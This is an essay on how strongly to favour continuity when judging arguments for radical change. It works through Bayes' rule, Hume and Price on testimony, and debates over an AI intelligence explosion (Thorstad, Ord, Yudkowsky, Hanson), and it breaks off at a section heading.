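# Should we presume that the world will not change radically? Status quo priors and first-principles arguments

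## What the dispute is about and how probability describes it

A *status quo prior* is a starting estimate that heavily favours the world going on much as it has. People rely on one, often without naming it, when they hear predictions that the world will soon change beyond recognition. Such predictions seldom have a long record of similar events behind them and usually rest instead on a *first-principles argument*, which derives a prediction from premises about how things work. The dispute is about how strongly the starting estimate should favour continuity and how far an argument should shift it. Most of the recent examples come from the debate over artificial intelligence, where people on both sides have put numbers on their views.

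### An argument and a reply

In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman started from the fact that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour. Skilled mental work on that little power must therefore be physically possible. If AI came to match brains, work that now costs a hundred dollars an hour would cost almost nothing to run, and firms would build chips as fast as they could to run more of it. AI would also control robots, which would build more robots and more chips. The number of people would then no longer limit the economy, and growth would depend on how long the machines took to copy all their own parts. Some living things copy themselves in days, so a cautious guess could be that the world economy would double every few months, compared with every couple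 of decades now.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised several specific objections and then a general one. He said that the story was cool but "it sounds completely whack", and that a listener might reasonably expect a more boring future.

Shulman's argument requires that AI reach something like the brain's efficiency, that robots take over the physical work, and that no shortage or political decision hold the whole process back for long. The probability that his conclusion comes true in this way can be no higher than the probability of the least likely of these conditions.

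The person who replies "too wild" has commitments as well, though they are harder to see because that person doesn't say which step of the argument is wrong. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to spell them out in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He had felt the same reaction to forecasts of AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. On his account, the reaction means that some simple and relevant way of looking at the matter makes the claim very unlikely, whatever the arguments for it. For example, when a founder says that a new company will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the many start-ups that never came close. So the sceptic is committed to a set of comparable cases, to the view that the new case belongs among them, and to some answer about what evidence would be enough.

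### Inside view, outside view and reference class

An *outside view* is a forecast based on the record of similar past cases, and the set of those cases is its *reference class*. An *inside view* is a forecast based on a causal account of the particular case.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes an experiment in which the outside view clearly gives the better prediction. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. The experimenters also asked when they had finished similar work in the past, and the students answered "1 day before deadline", so their past record was a better guide than their plans. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts the result but doubts that it generalizes very far. A student's next essay closely resembles the earlier ones and comes from the same habits, but there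 are no earlier machine economies to use for comparison.

Without such a stack, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Yudkowsky recounts how one contributor to the forum LessWrong grouped the expectation of runaway AI progress with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by that writer's count had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped such progress with the few past occasions when growth jumped to a much faster rate. Both took an outside view, but they made opposite forecasts. In reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. This seems right, because even the student's record is useful only if one thinks the same causes are still at work.

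The best-known argument in this debate provides an example of an inside view with numbers. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an economic model to test a version of this argument. The model holds computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed to see whether AI progress could still feed on itself and accelerate. This would require the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed one. The estimated return is 3.45 on capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do) and 1.07 on efficiency (the research that each unit of computing power yields on those tasks). Both estimates are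 uncertain enough that either true value could be below one, and the explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

That 49% is the model's own estimate, and the model leaves out some possible obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. A reader with no strong expectation either way might adopt a figure near 49%, while one with a firm status quo prior would treat the model as one piece of evidence and end up lower. Probability theory gives a rule for calculating how much lower.

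### Bayes' rule in odds form

The *prior probability* of a claim is the probability a person gives it before considering a particular argument or piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability after considering the evidence.

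The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim C and evidence E:

P(C given E) / P(not-C given E) = [P(C) / P(not-C)] × [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)]

If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 50, the posterior odds are 50 to 999, which is a probability of 50/1,049, or about 5%. The evidence has raised the probability nearly fiftyfold, but the claim is still probably false because false claims with this prior far outnumber true ones. Among 100,000 such claims, 100 are true and 99,900 are false. Evidence that turns up for half of the true claims and 1% of the false ones has a likelihood ratio of 50, and it accompanies 50 true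 claims and 999 false ones.

Other starting points give very different results:

| Prior probability | Posterior, likelihood ratio 5 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 50 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.1% |

Two people can therefore agree exactly on the strength of an argument and still assign its conclusion probabilities of 85% and 0.005%, because their priors differ. They can also share a prior and disagree about how strong the argument is.

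An argument can be evidence even if it reports no new facts. Everyone in Shulman's audience could have looked up the brain's power consumption, but a person who hears a persuasive argument also learns that such an argument exists. How strongly this supports the conclusion depends on how much more often persuasive arguments turn up for true conclusions than for false ones. If clever people can build a plausible case for almost anything, that ratio is close to one and the argument should change people's beliefs very little. The prior must also leave the argument out, so someone who used the history of economic growth to set a prior cannot count it again as support for the conclusion.

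Some sceptics attack the prior and others the likelihood ratio, and often they do not say which. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks published arguments about AI risk into their premises, finds that the investor Marc Andreessen explicitly assumes that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, but only implicitly assumes that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. The implicit premise is the source of the low prior, and it is the one Andreessen's opponents would dispute. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason magazine's review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes both complaints within a few lines. The reviewer calls the book's claim extraordinary, which concerns the prior, and dismisses the argument for it as "a daisy chain of thought experiments", which concerns the likelihood ratio.

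In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is mostly arguing about the likelihood ratio. He grants that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics but denies that they establish a capacity for self-sustaining improvement. In the terms used here, he thinks the same advances could easily occur even if no intelligence explosion were coming. Someone who expected AI to stall well short of these results should treat them as much stronger evidence.

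### Three meanings of "burden of proof"

Both sides talk about where the burden of proof lies. Klainerman holds that those who predict an intelligence explosion must explain how it would produce new concepts ever faster. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, place a heavy argumentative burden on people who think that AI will inevitably transform society. The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the courts, and *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) distinguishes five types of burden in legal argument. In disputes about the future, the phrase conflates what probability to give a claim, when to accept it as true, and when to act on it.

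Karnofsky uses the phrase in a probabilistic sense, in which the burden is the distance between a prior and the probability someone asserts, measured with Bayes' rule. One of Karnofsky's rough calculations gives any particular century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one, while Karnofsky's own estimate for the present century is 15–30%. Moving from the first figure to the second requires a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. More confident claims carry a larger burden. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who call the transformation inevitable from those who call it a likely possibility, and the second group has much less to prove.

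Whether to accept a claim depends on a threshold as well as on the claim's probability. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit if the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, argues that the presumption of innocence is a rule about what the court must conclude if the prosecution fails to make its case, and has nothing to do with giving guilt a low probability at the start of a trial. By the same reasoning, a person can decline to accept that radical change is coming without thinking it improbable. The form of the threshold is also open to argument. Lawyers usually describe the ordinary civil standard as a probability above 0.5, but Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, recasts it as a ratio between probabilities. Under a ratio test, a claim with a probability of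 40% could prevail over a rival with a probability of 20%, even though it is more likely to be false than true.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, explain why the legal model does not apply well outside court. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a practical decision. People in a discussion often want only to raise or lower their confidence in a claim, so it may not matter whether that confidence crosses a threshold. For example, a forecaster who moves from 0.1% to 5% has learned a good deal without accepting the claim.

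Whether to act on a prediction depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Judged by average losses alone, a precaution that would fully prevent a loss with a 5% probability is worth buying whenever the loss is more than twenty times the precaution's price. People buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down. Similarly, a reader who settles on 5% can call the prediction probably false and still favour preparing for it. Someone who tells that reader "you have not met the burden of proof" could be disputing either the probability or the decision to prepare.

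### Predicting the status quo and preferring it

A status quo prior is a forecast, and holding one doesn't imply approval of the present. A doctor may expect a disease to keep killing people at the usual rate and hate the prospect, while a contented homeowner may expect upheaval. Fisher and Severini separate forecast from approval by setting aside whether advanced AI would do good or harm and asking first whether it would transform society at all. Some people who answer yes look forward to the change, and others fear it will end in human extinction.

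The two are easy to confuse because a claim of radical change is usually inconvenient. If it is true, plans, careers and policies may have to change. That is a reason to want good evidence before acting, but it does not make the claim less likely.

A forecast should take people's preferences into account when they affect what happens, but the forecaster's own wishes should carry no weight. For example, the public's wish for stability might slow economic growth. Wiblin asked Shulman whether people would be frightened by an economy that doubled every few months and slow it down. Shulman thought some slowing was possible, but doubted that states would hold growth back severely without an agreement among the great powers, since each would fear that a rival was growing faster.

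### The main positions

One position is that any claim of radical change needs extraordinary evidence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad applies that standard to the idea that AI will far outstrip human intelligence within months or years. A second position is that this standard should be rejected because it would have ruled out past *transitions*, which are changes that lastingly alter the pace or kind of development, from the first self-replicators to farming and industry. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, gives the example of a hunter-gatherer 15,000 years ago who could not have begun to picture a city of millions. The third position is to keep the outside view but base the prior on all of history, including transitions, as Hanson does.

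Few people hold any of these in a pure form. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 75% chance by 2045. He leaves the other 25% partly because he might be wrong about everything, and partly as a concession to the outside view and to a rule of thumb known as "Nothing Ever Happens".

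## The case for demanding extraordinary evidence

The demand for extraordinary evidence began as an argument about miracles. In "Of Miracles" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered how a sensible person should respond to a witness who reports having seen a dead man come back to life. He argued that we should ask which would be more surprising, that the witness lied or made a mistake or that the event really happened, and "always reject the greater miracle". Everyone has encountered lies and mistakes, but almost nobody claims to have encountered a resurrection, so by this rule we should nearly always reject the report.

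Hume also thought people are bad at filtering reports of this kind. Surprise and wonder are pleasant, so marvellous stories spread more easily than the evidence warrants, much as villagers report an engagement whenever two young people of equal rank meet. In Bayes' rule, this argument concerns the likelihood ratio, while the argument from experience concerns the prior probability. The strongest case against predictions of radical change uses both. Such predictions have a low prior because the world has gone on much as before in nearly every year on record, and they are exciting enough that people would make and repeat them even if they were false.

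Anyone who applies a standard like this will sometimes reject the truth. Hume gave the example of an Indian prince who had never experienced frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. The prince was wrong, but in Hume's view he "reasoned justly", because the reports bore so little resemblance to anything he knew. A defender of the standard has to hold that it leads to fewer mistakes overall than a more trusting one.

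### Price's lottery and Laplace's urns

The minister Richard Price, who had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's work on probability, replied to Hume in 1767. Price pointed out that any particular lottery result is very improbable before the draw, yet an ordinary report is enough to convince us of it. If we rejected a report whenever a false report was more likely than the event itself, we would have to reject every lottery announcement. Price concluded that improbability in itself does not weaken testimony. Earman reprints the exchange in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) and sides with Price.

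The example refutes a crude reading of Hume, but Price concluded too much from it. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed why by imagining a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten and reports a draw from an urn. Laplace varied the urn's contents and the witness's motives. In each case below, the reported result had a probability of 1 in 1,000 before the draw.

| What the witness reports | What the witness says when not telling the truth | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the report is true |
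|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79, out of 1,000 numbers | Any wrong number, equally often | 8,991 | 90% |
| Number 79, after betting on it | "79", one time in nine | 81 | 7.5% |
| The one white ball, out of 1,000 balls | "White", every time | 9 | 0.9% |

The witness is equally honest in both cases, but the report is about a thousand times stronger as evidence in the lottery. A witness who misreports the number has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would seldom pick 79, so hearing "79" is very strong evidence that it came up. But a witness who misreports a black ball can only say "white", so hearing "white" is much weaker evidence. The lottery announcement therefore looks like ordinary evidence but has an enormous likelihood ratio, and Price's example fits the principle he meant it to refute.

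Price misjudged a case much like the white ball. He imagined a heap of 99 white balls and one black ball, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten, and he thought the odds were nine to one that a report of "black" would be true. In 10,000 draws, such a witness would correctly report about 90 black balls and wrongly report about 990 white ones as black, so only 8% of the reports of "black" would be true. Price did accept that improbability matters when it tempts a witness to deceive, as in Laplace's case of the bet.

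Predictions of radical change are more like the white ball than the lottery number, because many different errors in a forecaster's reasoning lead to the same exciting conclusion. The evidence would be closer to the lottery case if a theory of radical change had correctly predicted many details.

Several weak witnesses can also provide strong evidence together. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price's basic complaint was that Hume underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. Four independent witnesses to Laplace's white ball, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, have a combined ratio of 6,561, which raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 87%. If three of them had just copied the first, those three would add nothing.

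Earman sets a useful test for any account of evidence: good enough testimony should be able to establish even a UFO landing, but most actual reports of such events should receive little credence. Bayes' rule passes because it sets no limit on how far evidence can raise a probability, and the lower the starting probability, the stronger the evidence must be.

### What "extraordinary" can mean

*Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the principle from these debates to the modern slogan. Laplace wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proofs it needs. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for "extraordinary proof" of extraordinary claims. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the present wording in a 1979 book, while discussing claims such as levitation and alien visitors. Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Truzzi defined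 it as "unexpected", but Deming objects that different people expect different things.

If "extraordinary" means "having a low prior probability", the principle follows from Bayes' rule. A claim with prior probability p reaches even odds only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of (1 − p)/p, and a 90% probability requires a ratio nine times as high. "Extraordinary evidence" is then any kind of evidence with a very high likelihood ratio.

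Low priors can be informative. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* discusses the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported nine studies in support of precognition. Critics found statistical warning signs, but the clearest indication that the effect would not replicate was its implausibility. Groups of researchers are also surprisingly good at predicting which less exotic findings will fail to replicate. However, they have seen many findings hold up or fail, and nobody has comparable experience with predicted transformations of the world economy.

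Other meanings of "extraordinary" do not support the principle, because a claim may be new, startling or unpopular without being improbable. In the discussion *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Mary Murphy argues that claims look ordinary when they fit prevailing theories and methods, which reflect who has been doing the science. Deming cites geologists who proposed that a comet or asteroid impact caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. Critics invoked the slogan against them, although the geologists had iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread fire in layers of the right age.

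Deming proposes calling a claim extraordinary only if a massive body of evidence supports its exact opposite. Millions of observations show that a stone released in the air falls, so a floating stone would be extraordinary. A flying machine would not have been, even before anyone had built one, because stones have no engines or wings. Deming is right that novelty alone does not make a claim extraordinary, but the test excludes too much. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine could change one gear and say that every past failure involved a different machine. Deming also reads Hume as requiring more observations for a claim than against it, so that it would take a million and one floating stones to overcome the evidence of a million falling ones. But a single visit to a frozen river would have convinced the Indian prince that water can freeze.

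Similar cases should count for something even when they are not identical, and deciding how much is the reference class problem. McMahon defends demanding extraordinary evidence when a claim is known to be highly improbable or conflicts with well-established science. Radical change through AI breaks no known law of nature, so a sceptic has to show that it is improbable on other grounds.

### Thorstad on the singularity hypothesis

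Thorstad (2024) tries to do this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He makes his version of the principle precise by defining an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it causes a radical break in human history. Its advocates have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, or as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

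The proposed growth is also extremely fast. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Thorstad stresses that the hypothesis needs such growth to be sustained. Many quantities grow fast for a while and then level off, as world population is expected to do at around 11 billion. Evidence of rapid growth today therefore does not establish that it will continue across several orders of magnitude.

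For this reason, Thorstad thinks it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible, or to offer a few suggestive considerations for it. By Bayes' rule, evidence supports a prediction only if it is more likely when the prediction is true than when it is false. Most physically possible futures never happen, so showing that one is possible gives little reason to expect it. Many of Bostrom's examples are weak evidence for the same reason. AI developers can use better hardware and more data, but these improvements would also occur in a world where progress later slowed. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, before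 anyone had used up the easy discoveries.

Thorstad concludes that advocates owe "many excellent reasons" and that the hypothesis deserves low credence until they supply them. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry complain that both sceptics and believers often shift the burden of proof as a rhetorical move, and they want to state it in terms of Bayesian decision theory. Thorstad's version falls short of that standard because he gives no number for the prior, so nobody can calculate how strong the evidence must be. One reader of Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper asked what could convince Thorstad, short of the event itself.

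### Falling research productivity

The most important support for Thorstad's low prior is that research seems to get harder as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

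His central example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts on a chip about every two years. The semiconductor industry kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014 only by adding people and money, because each doubling at the end of the period took about eighteen times as much research as one at the beginning. Thorstad expects AI researchers to meet the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

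The trouble with this argument is that AI would change the supply of researchers too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard model:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and falls as researchers duplicate one another's work, while β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. But if AI systems do the research, labour equals computing power times efficiency, so L rises whenever A does. With computing power held fixed, the equation becomes:

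rate of improvement = k × A^(1+λ−β)

Percentage growth now speeds up whenever λ is larger than β, even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

In Thorstad's own example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over 43 years, a rise of roughly three millionfold, while the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold. If better chips had supplied research labour in proportion to their transistors, that labour would have grown far faster than the amount needed. This comparison is generous to the advocates, because new chips also require factories costing billions of dollars, and good ideas in software may run out faster than they did in hardware. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the return on efficiency is much closer to the borderline. In the discussion under Harris's summary, a defender of the paper granted that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle but said they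 are only one of five reasons for doubt.

Ord gives Thorstad more support on the most extreme growth curves. The model above can produce growth that becomes infinite at a definite date, as Bostrom's does, but only because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice an AI system has to design, train and test its successor, which takes time. If each round takes at least a day and adds a finite amount of capability, then capability is finite on any given date, because only finitely many rounds can happen before it. Infinite growth would require the rounds to get shorter, towards zero, fast enough, for example by halving each time, and Ord thinks this very unlikely.

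Growth can be faster than exponential without the rounds vanishing. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over from human researchers, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. Progress could level off far above where it started, so this path may be almost as disruptive as the one Thorstad doubts.

The same goes for Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks. He points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. That would rule out Bostrom's curve. But Ord reckons that a tenfold speed-up in AI research would deliver a decade of progress every year and would already be dangerous.

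Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, and he challenges advocates to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One of his examples is the Elo rating used in chess. However, Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord notes, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Since Thorstad wrote, the evaluation group METR has found roughly exponential growth in the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the computer tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

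That answers the challenge as he worded it, but it gives less support to the hypothesis. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task that METR tests, and such a system could still lack other abilities.

Other progress since 2024 bears more directly on whether the feedback loop can start. Ord reports that AI systems now help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Together with the advances in mathematics that Klainerman acknowledges, this is strong evidence against the view that AI would stall before it could do serious research. It doesn't refute Thorstad, who granted that AI might approach human intelligence but doubted what would come afterwards. Progress can also be rapid while research productivity falls, as it was during four decades of Moore's law. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period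 can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. This supports Thorstad's reply to Chalmers but also limits what anyone can infer from the eighteen-fold drop.

### Disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini think that facts about the technology will not settle the debate, because the two sides differ mainly in how they see history. They say everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology and be recognized there, on how far into the past and future one can sensibly reason, and on whether technology will keep growing exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate. On the last question, they cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years.

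Fisher and Severini illustrate the role of history with a dispute between Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a technological singularity in the 2040s, and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil took much of his data from Modis, but he sees long-run exponential growth in it, while Modis sees the middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten. Further study of the same data will not settle which of them is right. Fisher and Severini criticize both. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising.

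They place a heavier burden on those who predict transformation because of the three questions. These people must hold that machine intelligence is achievable, that the long-run past is a guide to the future and that exponential progress will continue. The point has force because, as with the conditions in Shulman's argument, each uncertain premise lowers the probability of the conclusion.

Some of the predictions don't need everything on the list, though. Shulman's, for example, doesn't need exponential progress to continue for long once machines can do human work and copy themselves. A forecast also doesn't depend on whether a machine that proves theorems is "really" intelligent. The sceptics must answer the three questions too, as Fisher and Severini themselves say, and anyone who confidently predicts stagnation must defend the premises of that prediction.

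Their better argument concerns the witnesses, in this case the experts whose survey answers Bostrom used to estimate when AI would reach human level. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators, and that people who take human-level AI seriously are more likely to respond. They also suspect that earlier writers on the singularity had influenced many of the experts. If so, hundreds of forecasts may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones, and the multiplication Price relied on does not apply.

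### Whether continuity is a strong claim too

A critic can reply by asking for extraordinary evidence that little will change for a century. Price wrote that if a solid of unknown shape has landed on the same face a million times, we should expect that face on the next throw, but we have no reason to think it will come up on every future throw. Likewise, a past with very little radical change can justify confidence about next year without justifying the same confidence about the next hundred years. To be 99% sure that no transformation will come within a century, one must put the average yearly chance at about 1 in 10,000. If the yearly chance is 1 in 200, the chance of a century without a transformation is only 61%. Laplace's rule of succession is one way to choose the yearly chance.

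The meaning of "nothing much" is also unclear. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy would be 19 times larger after a century. If research productivity kept halving every 13 years, a century of steady technological growth would end up requiring about 200 times as much research effort as today, which a population that is levelling off could hardly supply. Falling research productivity, which makes an intelligence explosion look unlikely, therefore makes a century of steady growth look unlikely too, unless something other than people does most of the research.

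Another objection is that the same future can sound ordinary or extraordinary depending on how it is described. "Machines will exceed us as we exceed mice" sounds absurd, while "Computers will keep improving at the tasks they have been improving at" sounds dull, but the two might describe the same events if the improvement went on for long enough. Equivalent descriptions should get the same probability, so the feeling that a claim is extraordinary is not a reliable basis for its prior if rewording the claim can remove that feeling.

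The defender can answer this by stating the claim in measurable terms before judging it. One participant in the discussion under Harris's summary suggested asking whether the economy will grow more than tenfold in a decade. That would require growth of about 26% a year, whereas tenfold growth at the recent rate would take nearly eighty years. A low prior could then rest on the growth record, which people can debate, rather than on a reaction to the word "singularity". This claim is also much weaker than the one Thorstad attacks, and he sets such economic claims aside, saying they merit serious consideration.

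A sceptic who demands extraordinary evidence need not predict a century without change. They can give the singularity hypothesis a 1% chance and still think it quite likely that the world of 2126 would astonish us, because there are many possible upheavals and each one is improbable on its own, like the tickets in Price's lottery. But then the sceptic cannot conclude that radical change of any kind is improbable just because each particular story of it is. The broader claim that some radical change will come needs its own prior.

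## The objection that this standard would have rejected past transitions

Critics of the demand for extraordinary evidence argue that anyone who applied it before life began, before people evolved or before factories spread would have rejected a true prediction of radical change each time. Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in 2008, in a blog debate with Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from both sides.

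### The first replicator

Yudkowsky begins "The First World Takeover" with the Big Bang, after which not much happened for nine billion years. Stars formed and burned out, but a star that burned longer or brighter than its neighbours did not pass those qualities on to later stars. How common a kind of object was depended only on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted, so stars and helium atoms were common and intricate objects were missing. Yudkowsky measures intricacy in bits, where each extra bit halves the share of random arrangements that would do as well. An object with 40 bits should turn up about once in a trillion random tries, and one with 1,000 bits should appear nowhere in the universe.

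The early universe had no cumulative search, meaning a process that keeps its successes and tries small variations on them. Stars made planets more likely, and planets made pools with the right chemicals more likely. But nothing in this chain made more of itself until a pattern that copied itself arose in some pool. It may have been a short strand of RNA, which can both store information and speed up chemical reactions, or a cycle of chemicals in which each helped the next to form.

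Copying alone would have changed little. Suppose the first replicator had a 1 in 10^30 chance of forming and then made ten billion copies. An observer looking at random places would be ten billion times more likely to find one, but the chance would still be only 1 in 10^20. Any mountain on the early Earth would have outweighed all the copies. Copying errors mattered far more. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves than the original, so they became more common and produced faulty copies of their own. New variations therefore kept arising from what had already worked. To show how little mass mattered, Yudkowsky imagines removing several tons of early life and putting in a few dozen cells from the distant future. Life would weigh much less, but evolution would have advanced by billions of years, and the lost mass would return after a few doublings.

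An observer who knew only what had happened up to the first replicator would have had good reason to dismiss the idea of a squirrel. The replicator had taken billions of years to appear, and a squirrel is vastly more complicated, so past experience would suggest that a squirrel should take far longer, and a forest of interdependent species longer still. This reasoning is correct for things that form by accident, but squirrels arise through copying with errors. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody could have foreseen them without a model of causes, because extending earlier trends would not have predicted them.

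He explained in a comment on one of Hanson's posts that the atoms in the pool behaved like all other atoms, and only their arrangement was new. Someone who understood the parts well enough could work out what the arrangement would do without having a similar one to compare it with. Hanson accepted this history but disagreed about method. He thought people had more options than loose analogy and causal modelling, and that what matters is which features of the old cases are relevant to the new one.

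The first replicator proves that a transition can follow a record that contains none, but we can infer very little from it about how often to expect one. Yudkowsky infers from the apparent absence of life elsewhere that replicators must be very improbable. If so, an observer who predicted for each pool in the universe that no replicator would form there would have been right almost every time. We discuss the exception because it is the only place where anyone evolved who could discuss it.

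### An argument about brains

In "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have seen all of history up to the first talking humans but have never noticed intelligence, including their own. One, the Believer, predicts that brains will build on one another's ideas and design complicated machines within centuries, although natural selection needs hundreds of thousands of years to produce anything comparable. The other, the Sceptic, had assumed that the Believer meant something like a 50% speed advantage.

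The Sceptic's objections are sensible. Animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and the best thing these new creatures make is a hand axe, which is crude compared with a dividing cell. The Sceptic also argues that there must be diminishing returns, and that brains can't make complicated machinery because they have no ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Finally, the Sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, so they should do whatever humans can do 95% as well.

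The Believer answers badly. When the Sceptic asks how brains will build anything without ribosomes, the Believer replies, "They'll think of a way." The Believer's one good idea is abstraction, which lets a brain that has tried a few designs learn something about others it hasn't tried. But the Believer cannot explain how this works, and the Sceptic compares it to clairvoyance. The Believer is nonetheless right, but far too timid, predicting at most that in a billion years brains might need only a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts.

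Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue knowing who would turn out to be right. Another author could give the Believer's lines to an admirer of dolphins, even though dolphins' large brains have led to no machines. Since "they'll think of a way" can be said of failures as well as successes, its likelihood ratio is close to one, and the Sceptic was right to give it little weight. The Sceptic would have had reason to give more weight to a demonstration, such as someone looking at two bad axes and then making a good one, because it would have shown a brain doing in an afternoon what natural selection does over many generations.

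### "Absurd" as a forecasting rule

Yudkowsky calls the Sceptic's habit the absurdity heuristic, which means judging a claim improbable because it resembles nothing familiar. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* quotes Yudkowsky's account of when the habit misleads people, which includes situations where they know the underlying laws. Most objects fall, but anyone who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should trust the calculation and expect the balloon to rise. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for telling investors that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, which it did two years later.

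The habit of calling predictions absurd also fails when familiar patterns do not last as long as the forecast period, which Yudkowsky thinks is usual over fifty years. He thinks the habit has worked so badly over the last few centuries that people would have done better to say "I don't know". He still accepts limits on what can happen, and points out that none of the twentieth century's surprises violated the conservation of energy.

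That last claim can be roughly tested. A common scoring rule penalizes forecasters by minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who says "I don't know" and gives 50% to every claim gets a penalty of 0.69 each time. Someone who gives 1% to every absurd-sounding claim gets 0.01 when the claim is false and 4.6 when it is true. Their average penalties are equal if about 15% of the absurd-sounding claims come true, so Yudkowsky is right only if more than that did. Cases like de Forest's cannot establish this, because they leave out the claims that people called absurd and that stayed false. Once perpetual motion machines and miracle cures are included, 15% seems much too high.

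Alexander argues that nobody can do without the heuristic anyway. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but he would have had to assume that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. To check that, he would have had to assume that they have no secret construction technology. Everyone stops checking at some point because the alternative seems too silly. As a partial remedy, Alexander suggests making predictions and keeping score. If a third of the things you give a 1% chance end up happening, you are dismissing claims too early.

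### Shulman's answer to "completely whack"

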